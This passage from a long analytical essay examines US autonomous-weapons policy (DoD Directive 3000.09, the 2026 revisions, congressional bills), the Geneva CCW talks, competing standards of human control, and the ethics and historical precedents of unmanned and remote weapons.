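Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which a person can do without controlling it by hand. A commander who orders a weapon to search a stretch of sea for an hour may therefore exercise that judgement before the weapon has found anything.

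Most of the detailed rules apply before anyone uses the weapon. Engineers have to test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It has to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. The controls have to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. The directive allows "acceptable levels" of risk of hitting the wrong target, and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

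The directive covers crewed and uncrewed armed platforms, including remotely operated ones. It exempts unarmed platforms, cyber weapons, unguided munitions, mines, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by wire or laser. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

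Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of purchasing for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

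Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are some supervised autonomous defences, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and some non-lethal weapons, but only for attacks on objects. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets for lethal force needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defence waives it because of an urgent military need.

The department now has to tell Congress about any waiver, and until 2029 it must also report every year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. But DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has told the public little about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is.

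### What counts as a selected target

A weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive if it is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify.

Under the directive, fire-and-forget weapons count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The directive sets no minimum probability, so a missile fired into a crowded shipping lane could still qualify.

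Just Security also calls the definition of a group ambiguous. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the search went wrong.

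At 30 km/h a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the scattered tanks could be anywhere within a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. Unless the drones can distinguish these tanks from others of the same model, they will attack any such tank they find in the circle. The officer selected a particular formation, but in practice the drones would be searching for a type of target, which does not count as a specific target group under the directive.

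The table applies the directive's definitions to weapons from earlier sections. Several of these weapons are older than the directive, and the department has not published its own classification of them.

| Weapon | Likely category | Reason | Where it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goliath | Exempt | The operator guided it by wire until it exploded | It could also count as a remotely operated armed vehicle, which would make it semi-autonomous |
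| Land-attack Tomahawk | Semi-autonomous | People choose the exact place it attacks | Hardly at all |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk of the 1980s | Semi-autonomous or autonomous | The crew chose an area where they expected a ship, and the missile searched it | Whether the crew had selected a particular ship, and how likely the missile was to find only that one |
| Predator with Hellfires | Semi-autonomous; the laser-guided missile itself is exempt | The crew select each target | The directive does not apply if the CIA operates it |
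| Remotely operated gun | Semi-autonomous | The operator selects each target | It becomes autonomous if it has a mode for firing at anyone in a set area |

The anti-ship Tomahawk is the hardest to classify. It was semi-autonomous if the crew fired it at a particular cruiser with no other ship nearby, but autonomous if they sent it to search for any enemy warship. The second use would need the senior review today.

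"Semi-autonomous" is also a very broad label. Read literally, it covers a gun with no automation, because the gun engages only targets its operator selects. It also covers a homing missile that nobody can recall after launch.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how people intend to use it. Some semi-autonomous weapons, like Anduril's drones, may be able to do more than their users allow. The directive forbids commanders to switch such a weapon to autonomous use without approval.

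### The changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. DefenseScoop reports that the memorandum also told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The government had published no new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese report for the Xinhua news agency that relays reporting by The Washington Post. No revised text was public in early December either. The department must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but it need not do so publicly. Officials may therefore have finished a revision, but the January 2023 text is still the latest that the public can read.

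Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, objected to the short deadline. In a 12 June letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He added that a host country might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked how the new directive would prevent this and whether the military had assessed the danger.

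*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the senior review into law and require weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Even so, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

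Responsibility alone is a weak requirement, because a superior can hold a commander responsible for an attack that the commander could neither see nor stop. The committee's draft is stronger because it also requires a means of stopping the weapon. But the operator of an unmanned weapon can stop it only while the radio link works.

A bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced two days earlier, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would bar an unmanned weapon that lost its link, including through jamming, from selecting and engaging any target that an operator had not already selected. A drone with terminal guidance could still finish its attack on a vehicle the operator had marked, but a drone that searched for its own targets would have to hold fire. The 2012 version of the directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, but the 2023 version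 left it out. Schiff's bill would also make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed to it.

In its version of the defence bill, the House committee asks the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves it more freedom. Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had also revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency, humans initiate actions under the current rules. The doctrine reportedly describes a possible change to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, because of the speed of future wars and the progress of America's rivals. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed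 the change and said the doctrine drew on several years of study. If the summary is accurate, the person's task could shift from starting an attack to approving or stopping one that software proposes.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners want to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. According to their memo, the defence secretary can delegate some powers if Congress does not act, and the command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons. The part of the memo that Vincent quotes does not mention human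 judgement, so the command will presumably follow whatever the directive then requires.

On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

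### Control, judgement or command

Many critics of the American policy want "meaningful human control" instead, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Supporters disagree about the details, but they generally mean that a person must understand each use of force well enough to direct or stop it. The Red Cross gives a reason for such control in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026). People who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where, so they can hardly carry out their duties under the law of war.

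The United States prefers "appropriate" judgement because it thinks no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level can differ between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. For instance, an operator has less time to approve fire from a ship's defensive gun than from a gun at a checkpoint. Another American paper from that year argues that automatic target selection can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. If so, requiring human control of every attack might sometimes lead to more deaths.

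That flexibility is also the American standard's main weakness. A force can call almost any level of judgement appropriate, and outsiders have no agreed test to show that it is wrong. "Meaningful" is hardly more exact, as Just Security observes, but it at least rules out a person who only presses a button when the machine prompts.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a third standard in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that meaningful human control assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage every detail, which becomes impractical as each soldier takes charge of more robots. Their model is mission command, which the Prussian army developed in the nineteenth century and many Western forces now say they follow. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out.

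Suppose an officer sends 20 drones into a valley for half an hour to destroy enemy tanks, and each drone can choose its own target. Under a strict version of meaningful human control, a person would have to understand and be able to stop each attack. If all the drones found a tank within the same minute, one operator would have three seconds for each attack. The officer would need more operators, fewer drones or attacks spread over a longer time.

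Under the American standard, the officer's decision could be enough if the senior review had approved the drones for this use and the officer had good reason to think the valley held only enemy tanks. Meaningful human command would require the officer to set the operation's purpose and limits and monitor it, but not to judge each tank.

Mission command works among people because they share an understanding of what the commander wants and can be trusted to act on it. A lieutenant who finds refugees camped around the tanks can see that the order no longer makes sense, refuse to carry it out, and answer to a court for that choice. A drone can stop only in circumstances that its designers or commander foresaw. Hepworth and colleagues give a mixed answer on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. They are right that one person cannot closely supervise a large swarm,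 but critics can conclude instead that armies should not use large swarms where civilians may be present.

An operator who watches a soldier through a remote gun's camera and decides to fire could satisfy all three standards, provided the decision involves real thought. The standards lead to different results only when a machine picks among several possible targets.

Britain's position is close to the American one. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons which identify, select and attack targets. It said a person might supervise the weapon as it works or set its limits in advance. Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, which goes further than American policy. But since a person who sets limits in advance counts as involved, Britain could field a weapon that searches an area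 and chooses its own target without calling it fully autonomous.

A state can also define a weapon so narrowly that a strict policy against it does not restrict the state. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its definition required, among other features, that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up anything it was likely to build. Hepworth and colleagues call the Chinese criteria implausible.

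### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

A group of government experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report is not binding. It affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), and it includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply.

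The final text was weaker than earlier drafts. According to a Washington Post account relayed by Tan, American and Russian diplomats cut several safeguards in a closed session on the last day. One would have required people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Others would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and users to consider ethics. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

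The United States raised this objection even though its own directive already requires reliable AI and human judgement. *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, published by Asharq Al-Awsat, reports that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement in particular. A government can rewrite its own directive in 90 days, or waive it, but needs other states' agreement to change a treaty.

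The convention's review conference met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. By September, 76 states supported negotiating new rules, including 70 parties to the convention, 55 percent of its members. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. Reuters reporter Le Poidevin writes that backers of a treaty, including Brazil, Ireland and several African states, want safeguards to ensure meaningful human control. Russia, India and Turkey hold that existing law is enough.

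Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. Russia's role in November is better documented, but both countries had weakened the text in September.

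Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. Campaigners were disappointed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the lawyer Beatrice Fihn, who founded an advocacy group, said the conference had only put the problem off for two more years.

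A mandate to negotiate would not have guaranteed a treaty either. The convention's members agreed in 2007 to negotiate on cluster munitions and gave up in 2011 without a result. By then other states had avoided the consensus rule by writing a separate treaty, which more than 100 countries have joined. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty and would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too.

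## Does the history of unmanned weapons justify remote ones?

States have not agreed on what a person must do before an unmanned weapon fires, so people who defend or condemn remote weapons often appeal to what armed forces have done before. Defenders say that armies have used unmanned weapons for generations and that a gun robot or an armed drone is merely the latest one. This argument from precedent has three premises:

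1. Armed forces have long used unmanned weapons, and people have accepted them.
2. Remote weapons with a person authorising each shot resemble the older weapons in every morally relevant respect, or are better.
3. What is acceptable in the one is acceptable in the other.

The conclusion is that remote weapons raise no new objection.

Few writers set out all three steps. Daniel Goure of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, came close in *Drones and the Changing Nature of Warfare* (Cato Unbound, 2012). He wrote, "Drones are not new," and counted both the V-1 and the cruise missile as drones. Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh, in *Drones Are a Challenge and an Opportunity* (Brookings), trace one pattern from the first ape-man to pick up a rock, through the spear, arrow and gun, to the Predator. Annis calls drones a "natural evolution in the science of war".

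Philip Alston lends the argument some authority, because he was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings and had pressed the United States for years to justify its drone strikes. He wrote that a drone's missile is "no different from any other commonly used weapon" (Alston 2010, reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*). But he compared it with a soldier's gun and a helicopter's missiles, not with the V-2 or the Tomahawk. His point was that the legal test is the same for every weapon, which is whether its use in a particular case is lawful. He then raised a "greater concern", that leaders who can kill without risking their own forces will be tempted to stretch the rules on who may be killed.

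The conclusion is modest even if all three premises are true. For instance, people have always objected to killing civilians by mistake, and that objection applies to a remote gun whether or not the weapon is new.

### Which of the older weapons people accepted

The first premise runs together two claims, that armies used these weapons and that people accepted them.

| Weapon | How armed forces used it | How people have judged it | Support for the premise |
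|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | Germany fired more than 3,000, mostly at cities | The Red Cross commentary on the law of war cites it as a missile nobody could aim at its objective | None |
| Goliath | Germany built more than 7,500, with little success | Its ethics seem to have drawn little debate, and armies dropped it because it worked badly | Weak |
| ICBM | Nobody has fired one in war | Its defenders accept it as a deterrent, and many people reject even that | None for actual use |
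| Cruise missile | The United States has used it regularly since 1991 | Governments treat it as an ordinary weapon, and critics object mainly to particular strikes | Strong |
| Predator | The United States has fired missiles from it since 2001 | UN investigators accept the aircraft as lawful but dispute how governments have used it | Circular in a defence of armed drones |

Only the cruise missile solidly supports the premise. According to Goure, the United States and Britain fired 228 Tomahawks at Libya in 2011, 112 of them on the first night. The Predator is a good precedent for a ground robot, but defending the Predator itself on the grounds that it is already in use would be circular.

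People objected to unmanned weapons almost from the start. Hough's history of American attitudes to drones, *Aerial Torpedoes, Buzz Bombs, and Predators*, describes a 1924 *Literary Digest* article suggesting that international law should prohibit the "manless airplane". Charles Kettering, who designed the flying bomb of 1918, later hoped its blueprints would stay locked up for good. In 1944 American commanders disagreed about steering old bombers full of explosive into German cities. General Carl Spaatz favoured targeting undefended towns for the psychological effect, while Admiral William Leahy called such drones an "inhumane and barbarous type of warfare". The same year, the military writer George Fielding Eliot called for a global organisation to police flying bombs.

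A defender can fairly reply that most of these people objected to weapons nobody could aim, whereas a remote gun is accurate. But this reply relies on a difference between remote weapons and the older ones, so it cannot support an argument based on their similarity. Goure himself notes that the V-1 lacked precision guidance and a "man-in-the-loop", the two features that matter most in judging a remote weapon.

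Whether people accept a weapon can also depend on who owns it. After the V-1 attacks on London, American factories built a near-copy, the JB-2. An American servicewoman had called a V-1 strike that killed 74 US soldiers "more like murder than war", but a newsreel praised the American version as a "super dream of modern warfare". Major General Bennett Meyers said the US Army Air Forces did not go in for indiscriminate bombing, but had a good robot bomb if they needed one. The JB-2 was never used in combat. The public's readiness to accept it is little evidence of whether using it would have been right.

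States can also ban a weapon after long use. Soldiers had relied on anti-personnel mines for generations before most states banned them. *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones* (Acheson, Bolton and colleagues, 2017) interprets the history of long-distance weapons as one of growing legal restraint, and its examples include the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states voted in 2025 to leave the mine ban because they feared Russia. Since governments change their minds about weapons in both directions, a long record of use does little to show that a weapon is justified.

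### What surveys show about acceptance

The public finds some military machines more acceptable than others. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 people in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses differed in whether they were lethal and in how much they left to people.

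| Part left to people | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the decision | AI studies satellite images to find enemy supply routes | AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Accepting or rejecting advice during combat | AI recommends safe evacuation routes | AI suggests options for attack |
| None at the moment of action | AI controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | An AI defence system detects and destroys enemy units |

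In every country, the average rating was higher for the non-lethal uses than for the lethal ones. The gap was widest in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine took over more of the decision, and the system that destroyed enemy units by itself came last everywhere. Yet its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

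That system was defensive, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met stronger opposition on principle. None of the six uses was an ordinary remote weapon that a person aims and fires. People would probably accept such a weapon more readily than a fully automatic one, but the survey has no data on this. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have seen what unmanned weapons do.

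A favourable view of AI in general was the best predictor of support for its military uses. People who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated its military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after controlling for their other views, age, sex and education. Moral opposition to machines that decide over life and death made almost no difference to the overall score, though it lowered support for the automatic lethal system. A high score in such a survey shows that people accept military AI, but not that they have good grounds to, since thinking that AI will help the economy is a poor reason for accepting a weapon.

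### Five proposed differences

The second premise holds up well if one compares a single shot from a remote weapon with one from an older weapon. The operator of a remote gun sees the target and can stop firing, which the crews of V-2s and ICBMs could not do. A task force of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, defended drones this way in *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014). The Dish's *An Unmanned Journey Down A Slippery Slope* (2014) quotes a concession that drones kill from a safe distance, "but so do cruise missiles and snipers' guns".

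Critics mostly point to differences that cannot be seen in a single shot. One can test whether a difference comes from the machine or the policy by imagining a government pursuing the same policy with another weapon. If the objection still applies, the difference does not come from the machine. The table also shows whether each difference applies to a gun robot at the front, since most of the debate has been about drones.

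| Proposed difference | Machine or policy? | Does it apply to a gun robot? |
|---|---|---|
| It stays over one place for hours or days | Machine | Partly, until the battery or ammunition runs out |
| It pursues particular people | The machine makes this possible, and a government chooses whom to pursue | Hardly, at 7 km/h and with a range of a kilometre |
| It costs its users little | Machine | Yes |
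| Governments use it often | Policy, which the low cost makes easier | Possibly |
| Governments use it secretly | Mostly policy | Rarely so far, since units publicise their successes |

A Predator B can stay in the air for more than 40 hours while its crews change shifts on the ground, according to Annis. Long surveillance gives the crew time to check a target, but it also frightens people below. An analysis published by the Stimson Center lists fear and restricted movement among "terrorist actors" as benefits of such surveillance. The fear can't be limited to terrorists, because everyone in the village hears the engine.

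Snipers have always pursued individuals, though at much shorter range than drones. Annis objects that the United States used drones against recruiters, propagandists and Afghan drug lords who financed the Taliban, people whom earlier wars had largely spared. The same objection would apply if snipers were sent to kill them, so it concerns the policy on targets rather than the weapon. Alston insisted that the criteria for who may be killed must not change with the choice of weapon.

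Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official who co-chaired the Stimson task force, dismisses complaints about distance as red herrings. In *Take Two Drones and Call Me in the Morning*, Brooks (2012) argues that people should worry instead that drones lower or disguise the costs of force. Money is one of these costs, though perhaps a minor one. The CIA made 239 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2009 to early 2012, according to the peace researcher David Cortright in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The same number of Tomahawks, at $3.6 million each, would cost about $860 million, which the United States could have afforded. It probably mattered more that a crewed aircraft would have put a pilot at risk over another country.

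Goure denies that drones make governments more likely to use force by making strikes easier. He notes that the United States had only a handful of drones when it invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. This shows that a government does not need drones to start a war, but critics are more worried about small attacks that a government would not make without them. Goure also quotes the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, who argued that drones hit targets that would once have required an invasion with thousands of troops. The drones saved many lives in Pakistan if the alternative was an invasion, but they added 239 attacks if the alternative was to do nothing or to rely on the police.

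Common Dreams' *Military Experts* (2014) reports that the Stimson task force thought drones had enabled policies that "likely would not have been adopted" without them. The panel was led by a retired general and a defender of drones, so it had little reason to exaggerate this effect. But the effect may not be unique to drones. According to the Cato Institute, the task force also noted that cruise missiles had once raised the same worry about making war easier.

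Goure compares the number of strikes in Pakistan with the 387 flights in January 2011 alone on which coalition aircraft in Afghanistan used their weapons. He infers that the armed forces preferred crewed aircraft. But Afghanistan was an open war in which the coalition could use either crewed aircraft or drones. The issue in Pakistan is whether there would have been a bombing campaign at all without drones, and we can't tell that from the Afghan figure.

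In a preface to the book by Acheson and colleagues, Christof Heyns, who succeeded Alston at the UN, explained why frequency matters. He found it hard to see a difference in principle between one missile fired from an F-16 and the same missile fired from a drone, and he thought isolated drone strikes would have raised few questions. He was concerned about the cumulative effect of a new way of using force.

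A weapon that kills fewer bystanders per strike can still kill more in total if it is used more often. Suppose a strike by crewed aircraft kills two bystanders on average, and a government approves ten such strikes a year, so 20 bystanders die. Suppose drones kill an average of one bystander every two strikes, but because these strikes seem cheap and unlikely to harm bystanders, the government approves 100 a year, and 50 bystanders die. Above 40 strikes a year, drones kill more bystanders than the crewed aircraft. The extra strikes might still be justified if they prevented enough attacks, but someone comparing only individual strikes would overlook that question.

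Drones can make secrecy easier because they have no pilot for the enemy to capture and show on television. According to Hough, this is why American officials could stay noncommittal when they lost reconnaissance drones over China, Cuba and Vietnam in the 1960s. Governments can also hide commando raids, and they sometimes announce drone strikes, as the United States did after killing the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. But a 2020 report for the United Nations found that the vast majority of targeted killings by drone receive little public scrutiny. Goure suggests that drone video could improve oversight, as dashboard cameras have done for the police, but governments would have to show the video to somebody independent.

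Many defenders answer all five points by blaming governments. "Drones don't kill terrorists, governments do," writes Goure. Heyns at first took a similar view, telling a UN panel that the issue was the legality of the weapon's use, not of the weapon (UN Geneva, 2014). In the 2017 preface he worried that the debate had become too legalistic. The change is understandable, because having a weapon can lead a government to choose policies it would otherwise have rejected, even if the weapon is lawful. Blaming the policy alone is convincing only if the government would have chosen the same policy without the weapon.

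The second premise is therefore false for the Predator as governments have used it far from battlefields. It is much closer to true for a gun robot at a front-line crossroads, which mostly does what a machine-gun crew would do there. Even then, the phrase "or are better" depends on what the robot is compared with. Alston warned that a team thousands of miles away may know less about local people than troops on the ground, who often struggle to get reliable information themselves.

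### When a likeness condemns both weapons

The third premise reasonably requires consistency, but someone who sees no difference between cruise missiles and remote weapons can be consistent by accepting both or rejecting both. If they already reject remote weapons, they should reject cruise missiles too. The history can therefore persuade only those who already approve of the older weapon.

Brooks once compared drone operators' screens to "having cameras in the noses of cruise missiles". MERIP's *Liberal Sophistry About Drones* (2012) quotes the remark in a hostile reply. The comparison will reassure readers who regard cruise missile strikes as a clean way to fight, but it may not reassure those who remember the people the strikes hit.

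A remote weapon that resembles an older one may also share its faults. Alston found in Afghanistan that international forces had too often killed people in crewed air strikes and raids because of faulty intelligence. If a drone strike relies on the same informants, its similarity to a crewed strike is a reason for concern. In *Automating Violence*, a dissertation on American drones from 1900 to 1970, McKinnon (2022) argues that planners long intended drones for mass destruction, including chemical and nuclear war. In 1928, for example, the air power advocate Billy Mitchell described pilotless aircraft spreading gas through the New York subway. According to Hough, he also wanted the United States to build such weapons and be willing to aim them at civilians.

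Neither McKinnon's history nor the Tomahawk's record proves whether today's remote weapons are good or bad. A modern operator who aims at one soldier is not doing what Mitchell had in mind. But a defender of remote weapons who dismisses the gas drones as irrelevant because people meant to use them differently must also judge today's weapons by how people use them.

Acceptance is also conditional. Many people accept ICBMs only as long as nobody fires them. Someone who accepts a Tomahawk strike on a barracks in a declared war has reason to accept a remote gun firing at the same barracks, but this doesn't commit them to accepting the killing of suspects in a country at peace.

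### The same history as an argument for autonomous weapons

If precedent can justify remote weapons, it might also justify autonomous ones. Homing torpedoes and missiles have steered themselves to their targets since the Second World War, and navies and air forces regard them as normal. A defender of autonomous weapons can therefore use the same argument to claim that a drone which chooses a tank to attack on its own does nothing new.

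The usual reply is that the crew of a homing missile chooses its target, whereas a drone that searches a valley for an hour may attack a tank that nobody knew was there. This reply is weaker for homing missiles that search a wide area, such as the early anti-ship Tomahawk, and those missiles are a precedent for autonomous weapons. It is doubtful that people knowingly accepted them, because few outside the navies discussed the technical details of how they selected targets.

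This version of the argument is a problem for defenders of remote weapons, because if what matters is having nobody aboard, the V-2 and the Tomahawk justify autonomous weapons as much as remote ones. Most of them do not want that result, and they stress that a person authorises each shot. But if that person's decision makes the weapon acceptable, a soldier's rifle is a better precedent than a V-2. Alston in effect argued this way. The history of unmanned weapons then adds little to the defence.

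Critics instead conclude from the same sequence that each step makes the next one easier. Heyns wrote in 2017 that autonomous force was already replacing remote control, and that armed drones were an early sign of the trend. He had also warned in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that the first states to use drones widely could set precedents that weakened the protection of life elsewhere.

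Engineers can turn a remote gun into an autonomous one by adding software to the cameras and motors it already has, and jamming gives them a reason to. Governments also copy one another. By 2017, 28 states had armed drones and 11 had used them, eight of those for the first time in the previous two years, according to data that Acheson and colleagues cite. Practices spread from war to policing too. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a suspected sniper by sending in a remote-controlled ground robot with plastic explosive, much as a German crew would have used a Goliath.

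None of this makes autonomous weapons inevitable. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them in war. The Ukrainian company that operates gun robots accepts remote control but does not want AI to make decisions. In the nine-country survey, support fell most sharply when a lethal machine acted without a person. Heyns himself wrote in 2013 that there was broad agreement that drones were not illegal weapons but no such agreement about autonomous robots. The warning is best read as a reason to adopt a written rule against autonomous weapons early, while few armies depend on them.

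### The long wish to spare one's own soldiers

Historians agree that the motive behind these weapons is old. History Today's *The Origins of Drone Warfare* describes drones as the latest form of a century-old American ambition to win wars quickly while losing few American soldiers. Other countries shared this aim. Hough notes that the V-1 appealed to Germany because it cost about 2 percent as much as a medium bomber and risked no aircrew.

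Bell, a historian, argues in *In Defense of Drones* that both the search for safer ways to kill and the unease about them are as old as war. Medieval critics scorned the crossbow because it let a poorly skilled archer kill a knight from cover. In the early sixteenth century, the poet Ariosto raged that gunpowder had destroyed martial glory. During the French Revolution, some politicians wanted free citizens to fight with pikes instead of muskets, as the Greeks would have done, and a sceptical deputy pointed out that France's enemies had guns.

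The wish has varied in strength. Bell points out that mass conscription made soldiers cheap, and that generals have tended to take more care of professionals, who are expensive to replace. On his account, an army's interest in remote weapons depends partly on how easily it can find more soldiers.

McKinnon disputes the steady progress implied by Annis's phrase about natural evolution. He says that development stopped and restarted, different people wanted drones for different purposes, and the machines often did not work. The abandoned Kettering Bug, the withdrawn assault drones of 1944 and the American gun robots that sat behind sandbags in Iraq all fit this description. He thinks planners kept returning to the idea more because pilots seemed such a problem than because drones were useful. Pilots died, and their grieving families took political action. Some pilots gave away secrets after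 capture, and others came to oppose the war they were fighting.

Bell and McKinnon draw nearly opposite lessons from this continuity. Bell thinks that politics restrains war far more than technology does, and that people who fear American aggression should worry about politicians, not drones. If McKinnon is right, planners wanted drones partly because removing soldiers from the battlefield would weaken political opposition to war. Bell answers that a government fighting insurgents is also harmed politically when it kills civilians, so it has a reason to be careful even when its own soldiers are safe, though this harm occurs only if people find out whom it has killed.

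## Is it wrong to kill from a distance without risk?

Many people feel that it is wrong to kill soldiers who cannot hit back at the person who fired, even when the target is lawful and the government takes great care to spare civilians. The American philosopher Bradley Strawser began with a similar suspicion, but in "Moral Predators", a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, he argued that armed forces with a just cause are often obliged to use remote weapons.

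### The duty to avoid unnecessary risk

Strawser's argument has four steps:

1. Someone who orders another person to do something good should not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps in a way that safer means cannot.
2. Remotely piloted aircraft remove the pilot's risk, because an enemy who shoots one down kills nobody aboard.
3. On some missions these aircraft do as well as crewed ones and treat everyone else no less justly.
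4. On those missions, commanders ought to use them.

Strawser calls the first step the principle of unnecessary risk. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes his conclusion that "we are obligated to employ UAV [unmanned aerial vehicle] weapon systems". Strawser compares the case with bomb disposal, where an officer who has a robot that can defuse a bomb as well as a technician should not send the technician to do it by hand.

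The duty covers only weapons with a human in or on the loop, and Strawser rejects weapons that leave the human out. It also applies only to good goals, so it does not permit a government to kill anyone it had no right to kill already. A critic of the strikes in Pakistan could therefore accept all four steps and still condemn the strikes. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* (2012), Strawser said that the actual use of armed drones tended not to be ethical. Later that year, in a passage quoted in First Things' *drone use is or at least can be moral* (2012), he wrote that drones "can be a morally preferable weapon" if they discriminate better than riskier weapons.

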